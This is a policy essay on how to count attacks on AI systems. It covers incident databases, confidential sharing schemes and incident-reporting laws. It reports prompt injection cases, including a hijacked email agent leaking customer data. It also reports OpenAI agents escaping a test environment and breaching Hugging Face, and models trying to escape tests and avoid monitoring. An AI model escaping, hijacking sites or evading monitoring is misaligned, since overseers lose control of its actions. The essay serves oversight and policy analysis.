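ETSI chose a loose design partly because it found three groups with different needs: outside organisations that collect incidents, governments that run national databases, and companies dealing with vulnerabilities in their AI products. It also found that AI safety and AI security require fundamentally different information. Someone studying safety might want to know who was hurt and how badly, while a security team wants to know how the attacker got in.

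ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out the incident record, which follows an OECD framework and mostly serves safety. The record has 30 fields, eight of which are required: the format version, a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. It has no field for the attack method or the system prompt. The date is optional, so a record could meet the standard but be unusable in a monthly chart.

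Attacks would be hard to pick out of such records. One option for how the AI system relates to the incident is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which would group people who trusted a chatbot too much with people who deliberately abused one. There is an optional free-text field for intentionality, and an optional list of affected principles includes digital security, but a dashboard would depend on submitters filling them in. The list of severity levels also contains "incident" twice, presumably by mistake.

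The attack details presumably belong in a third part, the "Security Container", which both documents announce. In June 2026 the responsible committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, listed the first two parts among its standards but not the third. There is also little sign of adoption yet. The sample directory in ETSI's first part has three entries, all for ETSI's own material, and the only database among them has an address marked as still to be decided.

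### AVID and MITRE ATLAS

AVID has run an AI-specific database for more than three years, and it grew slowly at first. Of the 10 reports that Krawczyk and colleagues found on its website, five were from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025.

AVID's collection grew much faster after AVID rebuilt it in early 2026. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports in one release and promised further releases every week or two. By 23 March, AVID's *Database* had reports for 2026 numbered up to 709, while the number of vulnerabilities was still 40.

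Most of the new reports do not describe new attacks. The first 58 in the 2026 series cover flaws that already had CVE identifiers, including the Langflow flaw CVE-2025-3248. The oldest flaw dates from September 2024, but a chart of AVID's reports by the year in each report's identifier would put it in 2026. The next reports cover dozens of jailbreaks that worked on one or more models.

Many of the rest come from garak, a program that sends a language model batches of test prompts and records its responses. On 16 March 2026, it produced 88 of the numbered reports from a single model, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B, with one report for each test. Some of these tests have little to do with attackers, such as those that check whether the model invents software packages. AVID explained when it connected the two systems that one more command after a scan turns the results into reports in its format.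 One volunteer could therefore add several hundred reports in a weekend.

This is a reasonable way to build a library of known failures, and AVID does not present it as a count of attacks. AVID distinguishes a report, which describes one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a failure that recurs. It also grades reports by strength of evidence, from an "issue" seen in a handful of samples to a "detection" that passes a statistical threshold. CVE records have no such grading. Grading suits AI systems well because an attack on a language model may work on one try and fail on the next. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeated, randomised testing for much the same reason. The form by Bieringer and colleagues has no field for how often an attack succeeds and should probably have one.

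AVID, the best-known AI equivalent of the CVE list, has paused its main list of vulnerabilities because, as Majumdar explains, people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This is awkward for the view that AI needs its own records, because the CVE list got started without settling such questions. AVID still records reports, which users can now sort by AVID's own categories, CVSS scores, ATLAS techniques or a scheme of their own.

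MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods used against AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary cyberattacks, and is organised into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Its case studies break a real or staged attack into steps and match each step to a technique. The Cline attack, for instance, could be written up as a prompt injection followed by credential theft.

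With only 31 case studies in June 2025, ATLAS can't show a trend. It is more useful as a vocabulary. The attack field in the form by Bieringer and colleagues accepts any method, framework or tool, and two reporters might easily describe the same attack in different words. If they chose from the ATLAS techniques instead, a dashboard could add up their answers. (MITRE also runs a separate scheme for sharing AI incidents in confidence.)

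### Flaws that need no attacker

Some researchers want to go further and record failures of AI systems even when no attack caused them. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that software security has an established process for reporting vulnerabilities, while people who find harmful behaviour in an AI system have to improvise. They propose a similar process for AI flaws in general. It would use expanded model cards, in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits, so that people could judge a flaw against what the developer had promised. An independent panel would settle disputes.

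*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), which both parts of the ETSI standard cite, makes a related proposal for a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send each report to every developer whose models may share the flaw. Jailbreaks are the obvious example, since a prompt that works on one company's model often works on another's.

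Existing routes for reporting AI flaws are poor. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 64% of 264 AI vendors had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, companies that accept jailbreak reports almost always require secrecy agreements that stop the finder from telling governments or other developers. They also grade severity by their own rules, so a flaw with the top rating at one company might be rated low at another.

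A single route for reporting all flaws would help the finder, who often can't tell whether an attacker could use a strange behaviour. But it would make attacks harder to count, because they would be mixed with other flaws. AVID's 40 vulnerabilities include attacks on malware detectors, but also a security robot that fell into a fountain and the crashes linked to the MCAS flight-control system. AVID's current scope is narrower, yet its latest reports still include tests for social bias. A dashboard of attacks could use a database like this only if every record had to state whether there was an attacker.

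### Paperwork, secrets and agents

An obvious objection to the form is that nobody will fill it in. A company reporting one vulnerability and one incident would face 35 fields, and some would require it to research where its data and weights came from. Experience with existing databases supports this objection. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly every entry in the AI Incident Database had the basic details, but that optional categories, such as the attacker's intent, were filled in inconsistently.

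Bieringer and colleagues agree that reporting has to be easy, and they suggest copying much of the information from model cards that developers have already written. Nearly all of AVID's early contributors struggled with its long form, so it now has an AI tool that drafts a report from a single web address. This makes the complaint less serious than it would have been a few years ago, at least for incidents that already have a public write-up. The tool doesn't help a company that hasn't told anyone about its incident, and a draft based on a news story can't include a system prompt that the journalist never saw.

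Secrecy is harder to deal with. Reporters are invited to attach the weights or even the full model files in the field for the model's specification, but few companies would give those to a public database. Many would also rather not publish their system prompts or a list of their defences. The proposed solution is to find the root cause and reproduce it on a public model. If a certain string of text made a company's chatbot repeat its training data, the company could show the same effect on an open model and keep its own private. Other developers could then test their systems with the same string.

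This should work for many prompt injections, where the attacker's text is short and the same trick works on several models. It would work badly for poisoned training data, because the company may never find out which examples caused the harm. Bieringer and colleagues say the root cause can be hard or impossible to identify. They mention cryptographic proofs that a private model failed on a given input, but describe the methods as immature. In practice, a public record would probably have to allow blank fields, with the missing details shared with a smaller group or with nobody.

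The form also fits AI agents badly. Its access field records who could reach the model, its inputs and its data, which made sense when the typical victim was an image classifier. In the Cline case, the damage came from what the model could reach: a command line, stored files that the release process trusted, and through them a publishing credential. The form has no field for an agent's tools or permissions, or for whether a person had to approve its actions, so the most important facts about the case would end up under "comments".

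The designers could probably fix this by adding fields for agents, just as the form already has a system prompt field specific to generative models. To keep the form from growing much longer, reporters could skip the hardware and the history of the training data unless they had reason to think these played a part.

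## The case for confidential sharing among trusted organisations

A company whose chatbot has leaked customers' data has good reasons to keep quiet. Customers may leave, the people affected may sue, and other attackers may copy the method, as the intruder in the Cline case seems to have done. Supporters of confidential sharing think such a company would tell a group of trusted peers what happened if the group promised to keep the company's name secret. The group's record could then include attacks that journalists and researchers never hear about.

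Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health-sector sharing group Health-ISAC, complains that legal exposure keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents, according to the group's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recently replaced a council in which companies and officials discussed threats, and the new forum lacks the old one's liability protections.

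### The aviation precedent

The best evidence for this view comes from aviation. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

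Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send reports. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can keep it as proof of reporting. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years.

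ASRS has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 in a typical year. Although the reports are confidential, ASRS publishes a selection in a searchable database with the identifying details removed, along with a monthly newsletter and safety alerts.

But NASA warns users of the database not to use the number of reports to measure how often something happens, because reports are voluntary and NASA can't know what share of events they represent. If ASRS receives 500 reports of one kind of event in a year, at least about 500 people thought they saw one, but the true number of events could be far higher. The mix is probably skewed too, because pilots gain most from reporting mistakes that the FAA might otherwise punish.

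An AI version would lack some of what makes ASRS work. Individuals can report to NASA without asking their employer's lawyers, and the FAA rewards them by waiving a penalty. A private body collecting AI incidents can offer anonymity and useful information, but it cannot waive penalties.

### Information-sharing centres

Companies have a similar arrangement in Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which collect threat reports from organisations in one sector, such as banking, water or healthcare, and pass warnings to the other members. Most date from after 1998, when a US presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up. Members usually agree to rules on who may see what, and a label on each document shows how widely it may be shared. The strictest label limits a document to the people who were in the conversation, while "TLP:CLEAR" lets anyone read it. WaterISAC's *White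 House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), for example, is a public notice with that label.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows private organisations to share technical signs of an attack, and defences against it, with each other or the government, and protects some of this sharing from liability. The law is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

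ISACs do not publish a combined count of the reports they receive, so outsiders can't tell how many concern attacks on AI systems. A bank whose AI agent was hijacked could already report the incident to the financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, and the public might never find out.

### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative

MITRE, which also runs the ATLAS catalogue of attack methods, has built the closest thing to a confidential record of AI incidents, the AI Incident Sharing initiative. Its October 2024 announcement listed 16 collaborators on the wider project, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, FS-ISAC, and the banks Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered (MITRE, 2024). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list, which leans towards companies that use or secure AI systems rather than those that build the leading models.

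Anyone can report an incident through a public website. MITRE removes identifying details and passes the report to a community of trusted contributors. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* says organisations submit incidents in exchange for membership of that community, but MITRE says only that it will consider the submitter's organisation for membership.

Christina Liaghati, who manages MITRE's work on trustworthy AI, told IT Brew that the form has few required fields, to make reporting easier. Bieringer and colleagues did nearly the opposite, with 35 fields. Requiring fewer fields should bring in more reports, but the reports will be harder to compare if most people leave the optional fields blank.

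The reports build on STIX 2.1, a standard format that security tools already use to exchange information about threats. A STIX file, called a bundle, contains objects for things like the attacker, the method and the target, and others that describe how these are related. A report on the Cline attack could link an unknown attacker to the technique "prompt injection", and that technique to a bug-sorting agent. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists among the useful details the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected.

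With this format, MITRE could delete the object that names the victim and leave the rest intact, but that wouldn't always hide who the victim was. Anyone who followed the news would recognise Cline in a report about an AI coding assistant whose altered release stayed online for eight hours. Blurring such details protects the victim but makes the report less useful to other defenders.

MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents it has received. MITRE Engenuity's *Secure AI* (2024) listed "incident sharing metrics" among the project's aims, and Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, promised faster sharing of anonymised incidents that year, but neither gave a count. The project has added public case studies to ATLAS, but after two years outsiders can't tell even roughly how many incidents the private collection holds. The project also accepts reports of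 accidents, so even a published total would not be a count of attacks alone.

### The AI-ISAC that has yet to open

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government proposed a confidential centre, the AI-ISAC, which DHS would set up with two other federal bodies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the plan for the AI-ISAC was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the Action Plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August. It could not verify progress on 33 of them from public information, and it did not mention the AI-ISAC. There is still no public sign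 that the centre has opened.

The government has launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, under an executive order of June 2026. White House (2026) describes it as a way to collect software flaws, prioritise them and coordinate repairs. AI developers take part, but mainly because their models are good at finding flaws in other people's software. The announcement doesn't mention reports of attacks on AI systems, so Gold Eagle could handle thousands of flaws discovered by AI without recording any hijacked agents. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the government had not explained how companies would join or how it would protect sensitive information.

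The purpose of an AI-ISAC is not entirely clear either. Cybersecurity Dive's examples of threats range from sophisticated phishing, which uses AI, to vulnerabilities in AI models themselves. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* opposes creating the centre, arguing that AI is one of many tools attackers use and that existing ISACs already share information about it. That is a reasonable point about attacks using AI, but it has little bearing on attacks on AI systems, where the missing reports would have to come from AI developers and their customers.

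Developers may also be wary of any centre close to the government. In June 2026, after some of Anthropic's partners flagged jailbreaks, the Trump administration imposed export controls on two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the jailbreak narrow, but took the models down and restored access at the end of the month. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that trust between the government and the leading AI companies is now low, and argues for closer cooperation to rebuild it. After the June controls, a company may hesitate to report a jailbreak to a federal agency. Pilots were similarly reluctant to report to the FAA, which solved the problem by having another organisation handle the reports.

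### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Confidential sharing would be easier to justify if publishing details mostly helped attackers. Researchers studying ordinary software have found evidence both for and against this.

Publicly disclosing a flaw does lead suppliers to patch it sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), used records from the coordination centre CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to study how long suppliers took to release patches. They found that disclosure made a supplier nearly 2.5 times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a supplier had a 2% chance each day of releasing a patch for a secret flaw, the average wait would be 50 days. Disclosure would raise the daily chance to nearly 5% and cut the average wait to a little over 20 days.

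Attackers also rush to exploit flaws once they are disclosed. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that malware had exploited before disclosure. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and after disclosure the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. That increase is a weaker argument for secrecy than it appears, because it measures attacks rather than damage, and many of the later attacks would have hit patched machines. The 312-day average also shows that attackers can know about a flaw long before the public does.

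In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared security flaws that researchers had published in full immediately with flaws disclosed through a limited process that gave suppliers and defenders time to prepare. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and spread to more of the potential targets, although the total volume of attacks was about the same. This favours a delay before publication over permanent secrecy.

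All three studies cover software from before today's AI models, which can find a flaw and write code to exploit it. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) puts the gap between discovery and exploitation at "mere seconds". If so, a delay that gave defenders a useful head start in 2010 may give them much less now.

The results apply best to flaws in the software around a model, such as the one in Langflow. They apply less well to hosted assistants, because the provider can fix a flaw for everyone before publishing anything. Publication then gives attackers little they can use against that service, so a long period of secrecy is hard to justify.

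The case for publication is harder to make for prompt injection, because the main benefit in these studies was a faster patch, and there is no patch for the underlying weakness. Publishing a working attack might just give it to more people. Defenders can still respond in other ways, such as removing an agent's access to credentials or requiring a person to approve its actions, but only if they know that agents like theirs are under attack.

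Colter and colleagues describe a case where defenders lacked a warning that would have helped. Ray, a tool for running AI workloads across many machines, let outsiders submit jobs without authorisation. Security scans left this out because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature, so a company relying on its scanner did not know about the weakness. Over seven months, attackers stole sensitive information and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked computing at almost $1 billion.

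Much of this argument does not matter for a dashboard. A dashboard needs the date and type of each attack, the kind of system and the result, but it could leave out the text that made the attack work. Reporting that 12 email assistants followed hidden instructions last month would help an attacker very little.

### Members who take without giving

A harder problem for this view is that members might not report at all. Suppose a report saves each of 15 other members $10,000, but costs the sender $50,000 in staff time and legal advice. The group as a whole gains $100,000. But the sender already knows what happened, so it gains nothing from the report and would do better to read everyone else's reports without sending its own. MITRE's offer of possible membership partly solves this by giving an organisation a reason to send its first report, but it gives no obvious reason to send a second.

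The US government has tried something similar on a large scale with Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free CISA service for exchanging technical signs of attack, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. An audit by the DHS inspector general, DHS OIG (2020), found that CISA had made little progress on the quality of the information, partly because few participants sent anything back. The audit recommended getting participants to share more.

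The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record, and to 105 by 2024. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal partner stopped contributing. Yet a joint report by several inspectors general, covered by MeriTalk, concluded that sharing under the 2015 law had improved in 2021 and 2022. That report covered more than AIS, so both findings can be true, but they show how hard it is to judge a sharing scheme even with inside access.

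The Internet Governance Project takes the decline as evidence that legal protection doesn't produce sharing, and calls the legal obstacles "a myth". It argues that companies stay away because government-run schemes give them too little timely and useful information. This seriously challenges the claim that victims stay silent because they fear lawsuits, but doesn't quite refute it, because an internet address is much less embarrassing to share than an account of how a chatbot leaked medical records. A company might need a lot of protection to share the account even if it needs none to share the address. Still, anyone who expects a promise of confidentiality to bring in many reports has to explain why AIS lost two thirds of its participants despite its liability protection.

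### What outsiders could learn from a private count

AIS also shows how a count can mislead when outsiders can't inspect it. The number of indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but DHS OIG found that one private company had supplied most of the growth. That company accounted for 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, so if the total was 10 million, everyone else together supplied between 1.1 and 1.7 million. A public chart of the totals would have suggested a tenfold increase in attacks.

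A count of anonymised AI incidents could go wrong in the same way. One member might report every failed prompt injection while another reported only serious incidents. A victim and its AI supplier might both report the same attack, and readers of the anonymised reports couldn't match the two. Readers also couldn't calculate an incident rate without knowing how many AI systems the members run and how heavily people use them.

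Supporters can reply that these are problems with what a sharing group publishes, and that the group itself knows much more. It receives the names before removing them, so it can spot duplicates, as ASRS does when several people report the same event. It could release totals every quarter, along with the number of members, the number that reported anything and the share that came from the largest contributor. An independent auditor could check the underlying reports, much as the inspector general did for AIS without naming the dominant company in its public summary. The group could also release fuller accounts once a provider had repaired the flaw or enough time had passed to protect the victim.

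Small groups would have to avoid dividing the totals too finely. If only three banks belonged to a group, a journalist might be able to identify the victim from an entry such as "one bank, customer-service agent, March", so the group would have to use broader categories or longer periods.

With those additions, a private group could publish a fairly informative series about its own members. The series could show, for example, that the same 40 companies reported more hijacked agents this year than last. It would not show whether those companies were typical, because organisations that join a sharing group probably have better security staff than those that don't. A member could still withhold its worst incident, because reporting would be voluntary.

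## The case for reporting required by law

A legal duty to report attacks would take away a company's choice of whether to disclose them. Supporters argue that every voluntary record, public or confidential, contains only what reporters chose to include. If such a record shows ten hijacked agents one year and twenty the next, attacks may have increased, or ten more companies may have decided to report. A law requiring every company of a certain kind to report every event above a fixed threshold would largely rule out the second explanation. It could also require them all to answer the same questions, so that their answers can be added up.

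The California Legislature used much the same reasoning in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models. The bill's findings note that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but conclude that the public still needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' reports fall short. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adds that compulsory reports should give authorities early warning of harmful patterns across many systems.

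### What happened when data-breach reports became compulsory

Governments have already tried mandatory reporting for leaks of personal data. Since 25 May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to tell a regulator about most such breaches within 72 hours. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received about 3,300 reports in the year from April 2017, when reporting was voluntary for most organisations, and about 14,000 between 25 May 2018 and 1 May 2019 (*GDPR: One Year On*, 2019).

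The number of breaches probably did not quadruple in a year. If it stayed about the same, organisations had voluntarily reported less than a quarter of what they reported once the law required it. The jump was bigger in Australia, where the information commissioner received 964 notifications in the twelve months from April 2018, 712% more than in the previous twelve months under a voluntary scheme. A chart that ran across the start of either law would show a large jump in reported breaches, caused mostly by the law.

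The Australian scheme also recorded causes. About 60% of the notifications involved malicious or criminal attacks and 35% involved human error, such as an email sent to the wrong person. An AI reporting law would also need to record causes before anyone could use its totals to count attacks.

Breach disclosure laws seem to have protected people a little, as well as providing data for statisticians. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

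### The rules that could cover attacks on AI

None of the main AI laws in the EU or the US states requires companies to report attacks on AI systems in general. The closest rules are these:

| Rule and start date | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (August 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | A serious incident, which under the Code includes a serious cybersecurity breach | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
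| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice, probably December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | No routine publication |
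| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (11 September 2026) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report later | A national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Some flaws, once fixed, in the European vulnerability database |
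| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
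| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | The same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly totals by 2029 |

Amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the obligations for AI in already regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it presumably has little practical effect before those dates. The AI Office will receive the reports when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online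 platform or search engine. An EU total would therefore have to combine the AI Office's figures with those of the national authorities.

The five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, or show this in some other way.

The three US laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest developers reach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one template of definitions and thresholds. Under the California text, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

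- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The risk must be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.
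- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

### Would an ordinary attack be reportable?

Suppose a travel company with customers in France and California uses an AI agent to answer email. The agent runs on a model from a large US developer. An attacker sends it a message with hidden instructions, and the agent replies with the names and passport numbers of 40,000 customers.

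The three state laws would not require a report. The travel company has not trained a frontier model. The developer has, but nobody was hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion, and it was the attacker who did the deceiving.

Article 73 would probably not apply either, because answering questions about bookings is not a high-risk use. The same attack on an agent that screens job applicants might have to be reported, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right and the leak could count as a breach of fundamental-rights law. The model's developer might have to report the leak under Article 55, but it may never hear about it.

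The Cyber Resilience Act would not apply if the travel company built the agent for its own use, because the company would not have put a product on the market. If it bought the agent as packaged software, the supplier would have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker had exploited a vulnerability in it. This assumes that the supplier accepts prompt injection as a vulnerability in its product. The companies that paid Aonan Guan bounties without issuing CVE records seem to have been unsure of this.

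The travel company would still have to report the leak, but as a data breach. Under the GDPR it would have to notify a data protection regulator within 72 hours and, given the passport numbers, probably the customers too. California's breach law would also require it to tell the Californians affected. Neither law requires the company to say that somebody attacked an AI system, so a regulator could count the case together with lost laptops and misaddressed letters.

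If a thief copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was physically harmed, the developer would not have to report it in California, New York or Illinois, however valuable the model was. A developer following the EU Code would have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days. The whistleblower part of SB 53 also counts weight thefts that cause loss of property, but that wider definition helps decide which employees the law protects and does not create a duty to report. The weights clause does not cover someone who copies a model by sending it millions of queries, because they do so without accessing the weights.

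### The Hugging Face breach

The first big test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The breach shows how high the reporting threshold is, although it was not an attack on an AI system. California officials said it did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it the most severe incident the company has seen.

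The officials' answer fits the wording of SB 53. The breach killed or injured no one, and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage. The clause on deceiving the developer comes closest to applying, since the agents escaped their test environment, but it is debatable whether that was deception and whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

OpenAI notified EU authorities. But EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

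California then sought the details by other means. The attorney general opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state sued, calling the breach "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A report due within 15 days would have been much quicker. OpenAI itself had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

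GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, responded to the case with seven recommendations:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular AI agents.
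5. Specify which data developers of frontier models must keep.
6. Try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The brief's first two proposals would probably have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. The first would also help with attacks on AI systems, since it would cover hijacked agents that did no harm. The fourth could help investigators tell an agent that obeyed a criminal from one that acted unprompted. But the brief is mostly about how models misbehave, and its duties fall on frontier developers, so a travel company whose email agent was hijacked would still not have to report it.

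### Tens of thousands of incidents

A lower threshold could bring in a very large number of reports. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in recent months. Readers could easily mistake this figure for a count of attacks on AI companies.

The figure counts occasions when the companies' own models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment, hijacking a website or trying to avoid monitoring. It includes both failed and successful attempts, in internal tests and in the real world. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, and in some tests the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave.

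The number of incidents a company records depends heavily on how much testing it does. In one set of tests where the task was impossible without escaping, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, the same model would produce 1,500 incidents in 100,000 runs and 7,500 in 500,000. If a law required companies to report each incident, the company that tested the most would look the most dangerous, and might start testing less.

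The UK's experience with data breaches suggests that companies will also report many minor events as a precaution. The Information Commissioner's Office closed more than 12,000 breach cases in the first year of compulsory reporting, and over 82% of them required no action from the organisation. The regulator still had to read them all, but minor cases are less of a problem for a dashboard, since they help to show a trend if companies report them consistently. However, companies may well report less as they learn what regulators care about, and the count would then fall even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

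Supporters of compulsory reporting could answer by proposing two levels of duty. Companies would send a full report on each serious incident and a short quarterly count of near misses, with the number of test runs or user requests that the count covers. They would list test results and attacks by outsiders in separate columns. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group of leading AI developers, makes the related argument that rules treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing may be too broad for anyone to act on.

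### Where to set the threshold

A threshold based on deaths or $1 billion in damage produces few false alarms, but also hardly any data. California's first yearly total could easily be zero whether attackers had hijacked ten AI agents or ten thousand. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a much wider definition of an incident, which includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

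Lawmakers may struggle to agree on which incidents companies must report. The US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The institute worries that the phrase "critical safety incident" could cause the same problem.

New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, according to Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), so it might be able to ask for data on hijacked agents without a new law. California has less flexibility. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

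A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee that companies will do it. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a large developer, defined as one with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require independent audits from 2028, but the auditors check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor might still find a missing report, because the framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents.

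### Reports that the public cannot read

Even a perfect reporting requirement is of limited use to a public dashboard if the reports stay secret, and all three states exempt them from public-records laws. California's legislators reasoned that the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials there will instead send anonymised, aggregated information to the governor and legislators once a year, leaving out anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a developer's security.

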